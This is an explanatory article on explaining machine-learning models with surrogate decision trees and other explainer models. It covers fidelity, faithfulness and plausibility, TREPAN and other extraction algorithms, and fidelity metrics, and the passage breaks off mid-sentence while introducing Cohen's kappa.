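# Using one AI system to explain another: surrogate decision trees, visualisations and auditing models

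## What it means for one model to explain another

Many AI models are too complicated for anyone to read. A bank can print out every number inside the neural network that scores its loan applicants and still not know why the network turned one of them down. One approach is to use a second model to explain the first. The second model might be a short list of rules that imitates the network's decisions, a simplified copy that researchers can use to diagram the network's internal steps, or a language model that describes those steps in words. The model being explained is called the target model, and the second model is called the explainer.

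The explainer may be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. An explanation can match everything the target model does, or sound convincing, and still give a false reason for the model's behaviour.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers coming out of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve *f*. For unit *i*, with weights *w* and bias *θ*, the output is

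*aᵢ* = *f*(*wᵢ₁a₁* + *wᵢ₂a₂* + … + *θᵢ*)

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the individual values or attaches a meaning to them.

A person can work out what a network does if it is tiny. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives an example with five yes/no inputs and a single output. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the output switches on when the total is above zero. A little arithmetic turns this into three rules that describe the network completely. One rule is that the output is on whenever the first two inputs are "yes" and the fifth is "no", since 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 and the remaining inputs cannot lower that total.

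This quickly stops working as networks grow. The networks Craven had in mind had hundreds or thousands of weights, while large language models now have many billions. The effect of one input also depends on the values of the others, so a reader cannot consider the inputs one at a time. The worst problem is that units in the middle layers rarely correspond to anything people have a name for. A meaningful feature tends to appear as a pattern across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns, so there may be no short description of what a single unit does.

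Much of the recent work concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict how a text continues. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, often dozens, and each layer updates it using the lists for earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. (Older papers, including Craven's, use the word for the output of a single unit.) An activation in a large model has thousands of entries, and a person cannot tell what it represents by looking at them.

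### Decision trees

A decision tree is the standard example of a model that people can read. It reaches its answer through a branching series of questions about the input. A lender's tree might look like this:

```
Missed a payment in the last two years?
|-- yes: Is the loan above $10,000?
|         |-- yes: refuse
|         |-- no:  approve
|-- no:  Is income above $25,000?
          |-- yes: approve
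          |-- no:  refuse
```

The question at the top is the root. Each question is a split, because it divides the applicants into groups, and each end point with an answer is a leaf. The depth is the largest number of questions on any route from root to leaf, which here is two. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) points out that every route also works as an if-then rule. This tree has four leaves and so gives four rules, one of which is "if the applicant missed a payment and the loan is above $10,000, refuse". Deeper trees eventually become too large to read, since a tree of yes/no questions can have 1,024 leaves at depth ten and over a million at depth twenty.

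To explain a target model with a decision tree, an analyst fits the tree to the model's outputs instead of to the true outcomes. The analyst collects these outputs by querying the model, which means giving it inputs and recording what comes out. A surrogate is a simpler model that is fitted in this way and then read in place of the target model.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and banks mostly shouldn't keep a network when a readable tree can do the job. When the data are tables of meaningful features, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Rudin's best example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes is equally accurate. The argument seems strong for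 loan decisions but is much less useful for language models, because nobody has a decision tree that can do tasks such as writing an essay.

### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Accuracy is agreement with the truth, and fidelity is agreement with the target model. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik define accuracy as the percentage of test-set examples that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the decision tree's answer matches the network's.

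Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers and knows who repaid. The target model is right about 90 of them, and a surrogate tree gives the same answer as the target model for 95. The tree's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the five disagreements are cases the target model got wrong. If the tree's accuracy is 95%, it predicts better than the target model because it doesn't reproduce five of the target model's mistakes, but those may be the mistakes someone wanted explained.

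More formally, fidelity is one minus the expected disagreement between surrogate *S* and target model *T*. This is the definition in Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, for the simple case where every mismatch counts as one error:

fidelity = 1 − Pr[*S*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*)]

The inputs *x* come from some particular population, and a fidelity figure means little unless it comes with a description of that population.

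An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly states what causes the target model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two. They argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

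An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do, as a further property alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

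### Perfect fidelity with the wrong reason

Perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness, though fidelity looks like the safest of these measures because anyone who can query the target model can compute it.

Suppose that in a lender's records every applicant with a salary receives it by direct deposit, and nobody else uses direct deposit. The target model approves anyone with direct deposit and ignores employment. Someone then fits a tree to the model's decisions. Splitting on salary and splitting on direct deposit sort the records into identical groups, so the fitting procedure has no basis for preferring either, and it happens to pick salary. The resulting tree approves salaried applicants and refuses the rest. It agrees with the target model on every record, but it splits on salary, which the model ignores. More records of the same kind would not reveal the error, but testing both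 on a salaried applicant paid by cheque would, because the tree would approve that person and the target model would not.

Lakkaraju and Bastani use a small example to prove that an explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly while relying on a different feature. Feature *x₁* is a random number, and *x₂* always equals it. The target model outputs 1 when *x₂* ≥ 0 and the explanation outputs 1 when *x₁* ≥ 0, so their expected disagreement is zero. Users would object to *x₂* but welcome *x₁*, so the explanation hides the objectionable feature without losing any fidelity.

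They also tested how people react to such explanations. Using records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail, they built a classifier that relied on race and gender, then fitted three sets of rules to explain it, all with similar fidelity (97.3% to 98.9%). Forty-one law students each saw either the classifier itself or one of the three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the classifier, 9.1% said yes, compared with 10% for the explanation that mentioned race and gender, 70% for the one that left them out, and 88% for the one that replaced them with prior jail terms and missed court dates. With roughly ten people per group, these percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too wide to be explained by small numbers.

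Conversely, an explanation can attribute a model's output to a feature the model never used. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model therefore could not show whether COMPAS itself depends on race.

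An explanation simpler than its model has to leave something out, so a determined critic will nearly always find an input where it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for particular models, tasks and regions of input. This seems right, though it leaves open the harder problem of how to measure that degree.

### Choosing an explainer

The choice of method depends first on access. Anyone who can send inputs to a model and see its outputs can fit a surrogate to it, even if the model runs on a company's private servers. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which usually means working for the developer or using a model whose weights are public.

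The meaning of an explanation also depends on whether it covers the whole model or one decision. A surrogate fitted across all inputs is global, and one fitted around a single input is local. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes in the target model's behaviour, while a local one is meant to hold only near its input.

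| Explainer | Access it needs | What it returns | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | Queries only | A decision tree that imitates the target model across a whole set of inputs | What rules do the model's decisions roughly follow? |
| Local surrogate | Queries only | A simple model, often a weighted list of features, that holds near one input | Which features of this input swayed this decision? |
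| Diagram | Internals, unless it only draws a surrogate | A picture of which parts influenced which others | Through what steps did the model reach this output? |
| Activation reader | Internals | A description of an activation in words, or answers to questions about it | What information does the model hold at this point? |
| Auditing agent | Queries, plus internals if its tools use them | A written report | Does the model have habits or aims that nobody has noticed? |

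An activation reader is a language model trained to describe the information in an activation in ordinary language. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents this approach as more direct than searching for individual features. An auditing agent is a language model with tools that investigates the target model over many steps, much as a human auditor would.

An explanation can still be unfaithful when researchers have access to the model's internals. Researchers often draw their diagrams from a replacement model, a copy of the network in which some parts are swapped for more readable ones trained to imitate them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a test based on matching outputs cannot distinguish between two different mechanisms that produce the same outputs, as in the salary and direct deposit example. Researchers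 can reduce this problem by changing an internal state and checking whether the original model's output changes as the diagram predicts. According to *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the descriptions that activation readers produce can also be incomplete or factually wrong.

Explaining one model with another is an older idea than most of these methods. Towell and Shavlik were extracting symbolic rules from trained networks in 1991, and by 1995 *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) had reviewed the growing body of such work. In the same period, Craven and Shavlik developed TREPAN, an algorithm that grows decision trees from a network's answers to queries. Local surrogates became popular from 2016 with LIME, which fits a simple model around one input at a time. In 2023 OpenAI researchers automatically labelled individual neurons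 in the language model GPT-2, using another language model to write the descriptions. Activation readers followed in 2025 and 2026, including natural language autoencoders, which put an activation into words and then try to rebuild it from the words alone. Auditing agents appeared over the same two years.

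## Extracting a decision tree from a trained model

To fit a surrogate tree, an analyst collects inputs, labels each one with the target model's output, and grows a tree on the results one split at a time. Growth stops when the inputs in each branch mostly share a label or the tree reaches a size limit. The analyst then prunes branches that add little to the tree's accuracy.

Most of this procedure is the same as learning a tree from ordinary data, except that the labels are the model's predictions instead of the true labels. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, justifies this choice on the grounds that every disagreement between the tree and the network is then a defect of the tree.

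The analyst also has far more data than in ordinary tree learning, because the target model can label any input, including made-up ones. An analyst with 300 patient records can make up thousands more and have the model label them, giving 30,000 in total. Labelling every possible input is usually impractical, since 30 yes/no features already allow more than a billion combinations, so the choice of made-up inputs matters a good deal.

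### Choosing a split

The standard algorithm is CART, short for "classification and regression tree". At each node it tries every feature and every cut-off value, and keeps the split that leaves the purest groups. The usual measure of purity is Gini impurity. If a fraction *pₖ* of a group gets answer *k*, the group's impurity is

*G* = 1 − Σ *pₖ*²

A group's impurity is zero when all its inputs get the same answer, and 0.5 when they are split equally between two answers. CART scores a split by averaging the impurity of the two branches, weighted by how many inputs each receives, so a lower score means a better split.

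Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and belongs to group A. Two analysts each query it with a different mix of 100 applicants.

| | Sample one | Sample two |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 in A, 20 in B | 50 in A, 50 in B |
| High income, in each group | 50% | 80% |
| Approvals | 40 | 40 |
| Impurity before any split | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Weighted impurity after splitting on income | 0.16 | 0.40 |
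| Weighted impurity after splitting on group | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Root of the tree | Income | Group |

In sample one, splitting on income sends 50 applicants down each branch. The model refuses everyone with a low income, so that branch has an impurity of zero. It approves 40 of the 50 with a high income, so that branch has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, and the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. Splitting on group puts 20 applicants in B, all refused, and 80 in A, half of them approved, for a weighted average of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Income has the lower average, so it becomes the root. In sample two the averages are swapped, so group becomes the root.

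Each tree needs one more split, on the other feature, and then matches the model exactly. Someone who saw only the first tree might conclude that income matters more than group, and someone who saw only the second might conclude the opposite, even though the model is the same. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes growing a tree greedily as a natural fit for interpretability because more relevant features end up higher in the tree. The loan example shows that the order also depends on who is in the sample, so a feature's depth does not measure its importance.

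Comparing approval rates directly is a better way to check whether the model treats the groups differently. In sample one, the model approves 50% of group A and nobody in group B. In sample two, it approves 80% of group A and again nobody in group B. Among applicants with a high income, the rates are 100% and 0% in both samples. This last comparison shows most clearly what the model does, and computing it only requires querying the model.

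Bastani and colleagues trained ten random forests, each combining the predictions of many decision trees, to predict students' grades, and extracted one decision tree from each forest. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, at the fourth or fifth level. The gap in predicted grade between male and female students averaged 0.49 points out of 20 for the forests behind those seven trees, and 0.25 for the other three. A feature can therefore affect a model's predictions even when the extracted tree leaves it out.

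CART has another bias that affects which features a reader sees: it tends to favour features with many possible cut-offs, because they get more chances to produce a good-looking split (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, *Interpreting Random Forests*, 2026). For this reason alone, income in dollars has an advantage over a yes/no question. Some algorithms avoid the problem by using a statistical test to choose the feature before looking for a cut-off.

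CART keeps splitting until a branch is pure or another split would leave too few examples on one side. In its classical form, it then prunes the tree. Craven gives the usual argument for pruning afterwards instead of stopping early. A split may gain nothing by itself but make the next few splits valuable, and an algorithm that stops at the first such split will miss them.

### TREPAN

Ordinary tree learning runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. With 300 records, four levels of yes/no questions leave fewer than 20 records per branch on average, and the algorithm must choose the next split using only those. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN avoids this by using the trained network as an oracle, a source that can label any input. If too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates more inputs that would reach it and uses the network to classify them. In their experiments, TREPAN considered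 at least 1,000 inputs before every split.

An input reaches a node only if it meets every condition on the path to that node. TREPAN generates such an input by drawing a random value for each feature, subject to those conditions. At a node for loan applicants with no missed payments and an income above $25,000, it would set missed payments to "no", draw an income from the part of the income distribution above $25,000, and draw the other features without restriction. It estimates the distributions from the training data, using frequency counts for categories and a smoothed curve for numbers.

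TREPAN's weakness is that it models each feature separately, so it could generate an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the network would still classify it. The version in Craven's thesis re-estimates the distributions at nodes where the local data look significantly different, which recovers some of the dependence between features.

Most algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node offers the most room for improvement, scoring each node *n* by

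*f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. A node that receives 40% of inputs with 90% agreement scores 0.04. A node that receives only 10% but agrees half the time scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. An analyst who stops the process early still has a tree that covers the worst disagreements.

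TREPAN can also use *m*-of-*n* splits, which test whether at least *m* out of *n* conditions hold. For example, a split might test whether at least two of these are true: the applicant missed a payment, the loan is above $10,000, and income is below $25,000. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs five splits to express the same thing. TREPAN starts from the best single-feature split and adds conditions one by one, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, for as long as the split improves.

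A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN is confident that nearly everything reaching it gets the same answer. The test has two settings: *ε*, the largest share of exceptions to tolerate, and *δ*, the acceptable chance of being wrong about that. When every input so far has received the same answer, the formula in Craven's thesis for how many inputs are enough is

*m* = *z*²(1 − *ε*) / *ε*

where *z* is the normal-distribution value for *δ*. With both settings at 0.05, *z* is about 1.64 and 52 unanimous inputs suffice. The user can also cap the number of splits. Pruning in TREPAN is minimal, and just merges leaves when a whole subtree gives the same answer everywhere.

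Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease from 303 patient records, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), recognising protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They capped TREPAN's trees at 15 splits and compared them with trees from C4.5, a popular algorithm that learned from the true labels alone.

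| Dataset | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: TREPAN tree | Accuracy: C4.5 tree | Splits: TREPAN | Splits: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

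The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. This is somewhat surprising, because both kinds of tree ultimately derive from the same records. The network had found a pattern that C4.5 missed, and TREPAN could copy it using thousands of extra queries. For someone who wants an explanation, though, the fidelity column matters more, and the promoter tree did poorly there, agreeing with the true labels more often than with the network it was supposed to explain.

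The split counts also make TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one *m*-of-*n* split can contain many conditions. Its protein-coding tree has 36 conditions, far fewer than the 155 in C4.5's, but its promoter tree has 23.8, compared with 11.2 for C4.5. In his thesis, Craven let the trees grow to 31 splits and used 10,000 inputs per node. Fidelity rose on all four datasets, reaching 89.1% on promoters, but the promoter trees contained 105.5 conditions on average, compared with 7 for C4.5. The larger trees seem unlikely to be easier to read.

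Craven also removed parts of TREPAN to see which mattered. Without made-up inputs, fidelity got clearly worse on three of six tasks and barely changed on two. On the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, fidelity improved from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in the telephone data depend heavily on one another, so TREPAN's method of drawing each one separately produced misleading inputs. Expanding the best node first gave almost the same fidelity as growing the tree level by level.

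His most encouraging result came from a network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with only four splits chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreements came when the network gave stopping and continuing about equal ratings, so the tree matched nearly all the decisions where the network rated one action clearly higher.

### Sampling deeper in the tree

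*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a longer paper on the same method, refines how the algorithm generates its inputs. The algorithm first fits a mixture of bell curves to the training data. Each component represents a cluster of similar inputs, so the mixture can capture some of the dependence between features that a separate distribution for each feature would miss.

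Bastani and colleagues' algorithm then samples directly from the part of this mixture that satisfies a node's constraints, a method they call active sampling. The "born-again trees" that Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996 use a simpler procedure, drawing inputs from the whole distribution and discarding those that don't reach the node. If only one input in a thousand reaches the node, getting a thousand usable inputs takes about a million draws with the simpler procedure and a thousand with active sampling.

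To choose a split, the algorithm uses Gini impurity weighted by how many inputs the node receives. For a target model *f* and a node with constraints *C*,

*H*(*f*, *C*) = (1 − Σ Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y* | *C*]²) × Pr[*C*]

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. The gain from a split is the node's *H* minus the *H* of its two children. At every step the algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain, and it stops early if the best available gain is zero.

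Bastani and colleagues prove that this process converges. Let *T** be the tree that the greedy procedure would produce with infinite data. For any *ε* and *δ* above zero, there is a number of samples per split for which, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the extracted tree agrees with *T** on at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of inputs.

The theorem concerns only agreement with *T**, the best tree the greedy procedure can produce at a given size, and *T** may itself be a poor imitation of the target model. The agreement is over inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, which may not resemble real ones. The proof also assumes that no two splits tie for best. Ties are unlikely with continuous measurements, but the earlier salary and direct-deposit example was a tie.

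In practice, more data made the trees more stable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model and measured how often two of them had the same question at the same position. The questions matched 52% of the time with 2,000 samples per split and 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. Even with 20,000 samples, about a third of the questions in a tree would probably be different if someone ran the extraction again.

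#### Diabetes risk

The main experiment used a random forest that predicts the risk of type II diabetes from diagnosis codes, prescriptions and demographics. The data had 384 features and came from 578 patients of one healthcare provider, 404 of them in the training set. With nearly as many features as training patients, a tree fitted only to the original records would overfit badly.

Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a 31-node tree extracted from the forest and about a rule list, which is a chain of if-then-else rules. They did better with the tree even though it was much larger. One question asked which parts of the explanation applied to patients taking arthritis medication, and 91% answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the rule list. The students already knew how decision trees work, so the result may not carry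 over to doctors or patients. Being able to read the tree also doesn't show that the tree is right about the forest. To check that, Bastani and colleagues compared the correct answers under each explanation with the forest's behaviour on four of the questions. The tree matched on all four and the rule list on three.

The tree also unexpectedly classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician confirmed that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had recently seen a doctor, who may also have started treating their diabetes risk. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in the same age and cholesterol group with no previous doctor's visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one.

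The forest had therefore learned a real correlation that would be dangerous to act on. If a hospital used the forest to decide who gets preventive care, it could withdraw care from patients whose risk was low because they were receiving that care. Bastani and colleagues checked that the effect was present in the forest as well as the tree. They note that a standard ranking of features by overall influence would have missed it, since none of these diagnoses made the top 40. A diagnosis of abdominal pain, for example, had a slightly positive correlation with high risk across all patients but a negative one within this group. I think the best argument for global surrogate trees is that they can reveal an effect confined to a subgroup that nobody had thought to look at.

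#### Balancing a pole

The second experiment was on a controller for cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a program moves a cart left or right to balance a pole on top. A seven-node tree from Bastani and colleagues' companion paper reduces the controller to one rule: move right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. The tree earned an average reward of 152.3 when it controlled the cart, compared with 200 for the original controller.

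The rule treats left and right differently, although the physics is the same in both directions. In the simulation the cart starts by moving left, so the controller rarely encountered the opposite situation. The larger tree in the main paper also depended on the cart's position, which should be irrelevant. Both findings suggest that the controller might fail from a different starting point.

Cart-pole also shows how much a few disagreements can matter when each decision affects the next. A 31-node tree built with active sampling agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test situations, and a CART tree of the same size agreed on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the first received a reward of 190 and the second only 35.6.

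### Comparing two models

A bank about to replace its loan model will want to know which applicants the new model treats differently. Extracting a tree from each model and comparing them by eye works badly, because the trees can look entirely different even when the models agree. In the loan example, this happened with two trees extracted from the same model.

*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) proposed growing the two trees together as a joint surrogate tree. Both models label the same inputs, and at each node the algorithm chooses the split with the lowest total impurity across the two sets of labels, so the trees share a trunk. They separate only at nodes where at least one model's labels are already perfectly sorted or would be after one more split. Below that point each model gets its own subtree, and wherever two overlapping leaves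 give different answers, the conditions leading to them form a rule. For example, a rule might be that the two models disagree about applicants with incomes between $25,000 and $30,000 and no missed payments.

Haldar and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models on 13 datasets, with trees of at most six levels. Joint trees needed 21 rules on average to describe the differences, compared with 337 for separate trees. Both sets of rules were about equally precise, meaning that a similar share of the inputs they flagged were real disagreements. But the joint trees' recall, the share of real disagreements that the rules catch, was 23% lower on average. The method failed altogether on some pairs. Two models of the waveform dataset disagreed on 11% of inputs, and the joint tree's rules caught 2% of those disagreements with a precision of 10%, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

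When it works, the method can find side effects of changing a model. A company had once adjusted an advertising model because it predicted too many purchases among people who didn't own their homes. The joint tree showed that the adjustment had made this problem worse for non-homeowners younger than 25 or older than 34, because the new model predicted purchases for them where the old one had not.

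### When the tree has to be enormous

Some rules that are simple to state need a large decision tree. One example is parity, where a model outputs "yes" when an odd number of its *n* yes/no features are "yes". Changing any one feature changes the output, so a leaf reached without testing every feature is wrong for half of the possible inputs that reach it. A correct tree must therefore test all *n* features on every path, which takes 2*ⁿ* leaves, or 1,024 for ten features.

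If every combination of features is equally common, an algorithm that chooses one split at a time can't find a useful first split. Half the inputs are odd, and after a split on any feature, half the inputs in each branch are still odd, so the impurity stays at 0.5. The same is true of every later split until the last feature on a path. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm stops when the best gain is zero, so with exact probabilities it would return a single leaf that is right half the time.

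A tree with *m*-of-*n* splits could handle ten-feature parity with 11 leaves, by testing whether at least one feature is "yes", then at least two, and so on. TREPAN can't build this tree because it doesn't allow the same feature in two *m*-of-*n* splits on one route. This restriction makes it easier to generate inputs.

Exact parity is probably rare in real models, but milder versions of the problem are common. If a model approves loans below a third of the applicant's income, the boundary between approval and refusal is a slanted line on a plot of loan size against income. A tree that compares one feature at a time with a fixed number has to approximate that line with a staircase, and a closer approximation needs more steps.

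*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes fitting CART trees to 100,000 recorded decisions of neural networks that control a team of agents. Each agent's tree had about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. Trees this large are too big for a person to read, but a computer can still check them for violations of a safety rule. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trees produced by VIPER, an earlier algorithm for extracting trees from controllers, also let engineers verify properties such as stability and robustness. A guarantee about the tree applies to the deployed system only if the tree replaces the network or matches it exactly.

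Even large trees can perform much worse than the original model. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports the rewards of controllers before and after conversion to trees with a size limit of 1,024. The tree scored 488 on cart-pole, against the network's 500. On two simulated running robots, which are harder to control because they have many joints to coordinate, the trees scored 5,023 and 1,815, against the networks' 8,898 and 3,917.

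Some target models can be converted into an exact tree. Random forests already consist of trees, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer showing that any such forest can be compiled into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every input. That tree may still be far too big to read. Vidal and Schiffer also showed that even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

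Instead of shrinking a large tree, a user can query it. REASONX (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) is a tool that translates a tree into sets of linear inequalities, so that a user can describe an input only partly and find out what the tree would predict under different conditions. Their example is a cup of water in a room at −10 °C with a heater. Without knowing the heater's setting, the user can learn that the tree predicts liquid water if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees, and something else otherwise. A loan applicant could similarly ask what income would be enough, given the rest of the application. The answers describe the tree, and State and colleagues stress that they apply to the target model only if the tree's fidelity is high.

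### Extraction from current models

Tabular models remain the most natural target for surrogate trees. In the broadest recent comparison, Mairhöfer and colleagues tried 12 ways of simplifying random forests on 11 simulated problems and 67 real datasets. No method was best at everything, and the methods that came closest to a forest's predictions were often not the ones that used the same variables as the forest. In the classification simulations, picking the most typical tree from the forest, without fitting a new one, gave the closest match on variables. That tree can be deep and can split on pure noise. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to predict what the forest will do or to learn which variables it relies on, and may need a different tree for each.

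Language models can now write surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical risk models and wrote a formula to imitate each one. The formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's formulas, but they had a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. The language model's formulas were least accurate for neural networks, where they accounted for 92.3% of the variation. These surrogates were sums of terms rather than trees, but they involve the same trade-off between fidelity and length.

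Extracting a decision tree from a language model is harder because a tree needs a fixed list of input features, while a language model accepts any text. Researchers avoid this problem by studying one narrow question at a time. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) does this for medical risk, using inputs such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and reports biases and inaccuracies in what the language model had learned.

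In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues studied gender bias about occupations by extracting trees from BERT-family language models, which are older and smaller than today's chatbots. The trees indicated such bias, in line with earlier studies, and made it easy to see which occupations it affected most. They approximated only parts of each model because, the researchers noted, approximating a whole language model could be computationally infeasible.

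They also worked out how many queries it takes to guarantee a tree's fidelity. In the simplest case, where the tree matches the model on all *m* randomly drawn queries, a classical result guarantees a fidelity of at least 1 − *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided that

*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) × ln(|*H*|/*δ*)

Here |*H*| is the number of different trees the algorithm could have produced. For trees with 15 splits on 50 yes/no features, and *ε* and *δ* both at 0.1, this comes to about 900 queries. Ozaki and colleagues extended the result to trees that get a few of the queries wrong, as they usually do. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn the same way as the queries, so for a language model it applies to one family of test sentences.

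A successful extraction doesn't mean that the language model contains a tree. *Pando* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers train a language model to follow a random decision tree over ten named fields, such as a film's release year. They can then test explanations against a known right answer. They don't claim that the trained model stores its policy as a tree.

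## Measuring how closely a surrogate agrees with the model

To measure fidelity, an analyst gives the same inputs to the surrogate and the target model and compares their answers. These inputs must not have been used to fit the surrogate. A tree with enough leaves can memorise the model's answer to every input in its training sample, so agreement on that sample proves little. An analyst who tries several trees and keeps the best one needs another fresh set of inputs to measure its fidelity, because its earlier score may have been partly due to luck.

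For a classifier, fidelity is simply the share of these test inputs on which the two give the same label.

Exact matches are rare when the output is a number, such as a predicted medical bill. For a surrogate *S*, a target model *T* and *n* test inputs, the usual measures are then root mean square error (RMSE) and *R*²:

RMSE = √[ Σ (*T*(*xᵢ*) − *S*(*xᵢ*))² / *n* ]

*R*² = 1 − Σ (*T*(*xᵢ*) − *S*(*xᵢ*))² / Σ (*T*(*xᵢ*) − *T̄*)²

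where *T̄* is the average of the model's outputs. RMSE has the same units as the output, so for bills it is in dollars. *R*² compares the surrogate with someone who guesses *T̄* every time. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate no better than that constant guess, and negative for a worse one.

It helps to report both RMSE and *R*², because *R*² depends on how much the model's outputs vary. Suppose a surrogate's RMSE is $500. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of $2,000, *R*² is 1 − 500²/2,000², or 0.94. Among a group of similar patients whose outputs have a standard deviation of only $600, the same RMSE gives an *R*² of 0.31.

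Many classifiers compute a probability and then convert it to a label. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label. A surrogate can therefore match every label the model gives and still differ from it in confidence. An analyst can detect this by comparing the surrogate's probabilities with the model's.

Papers also use "fidelity" to mean different things. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines it as the average error between surrogate and model, so a lower value means closer agreement.

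### When one answer is much more common

*R*² compares the surrogate with a constant guess, but the share of matching labels does not. This matters when the model gives one answer most of the time.

Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 loan applicants and approves 50. A tree with a single leaf that always predicts refusal has 95% fidelity, although it misses all 50 approvals and contains no information about how the model chooses. A larger tree approves 40 applicants, 30 of whom the model also approves.

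| | Model approves | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger tree approves | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Larger tree refuses | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The larger tree agrees with the model on 970 applicants, so its fidelity is 97%, only two percentage points above the useless tree's. But it finds 30 of the model's 50 approvals, or 60%.

Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this problem. It compares the observed agreement *pₒ* with the agreement *pₑ* that would arise by chance if the tree and the model each kept their own approval rate but chose applicants independently:

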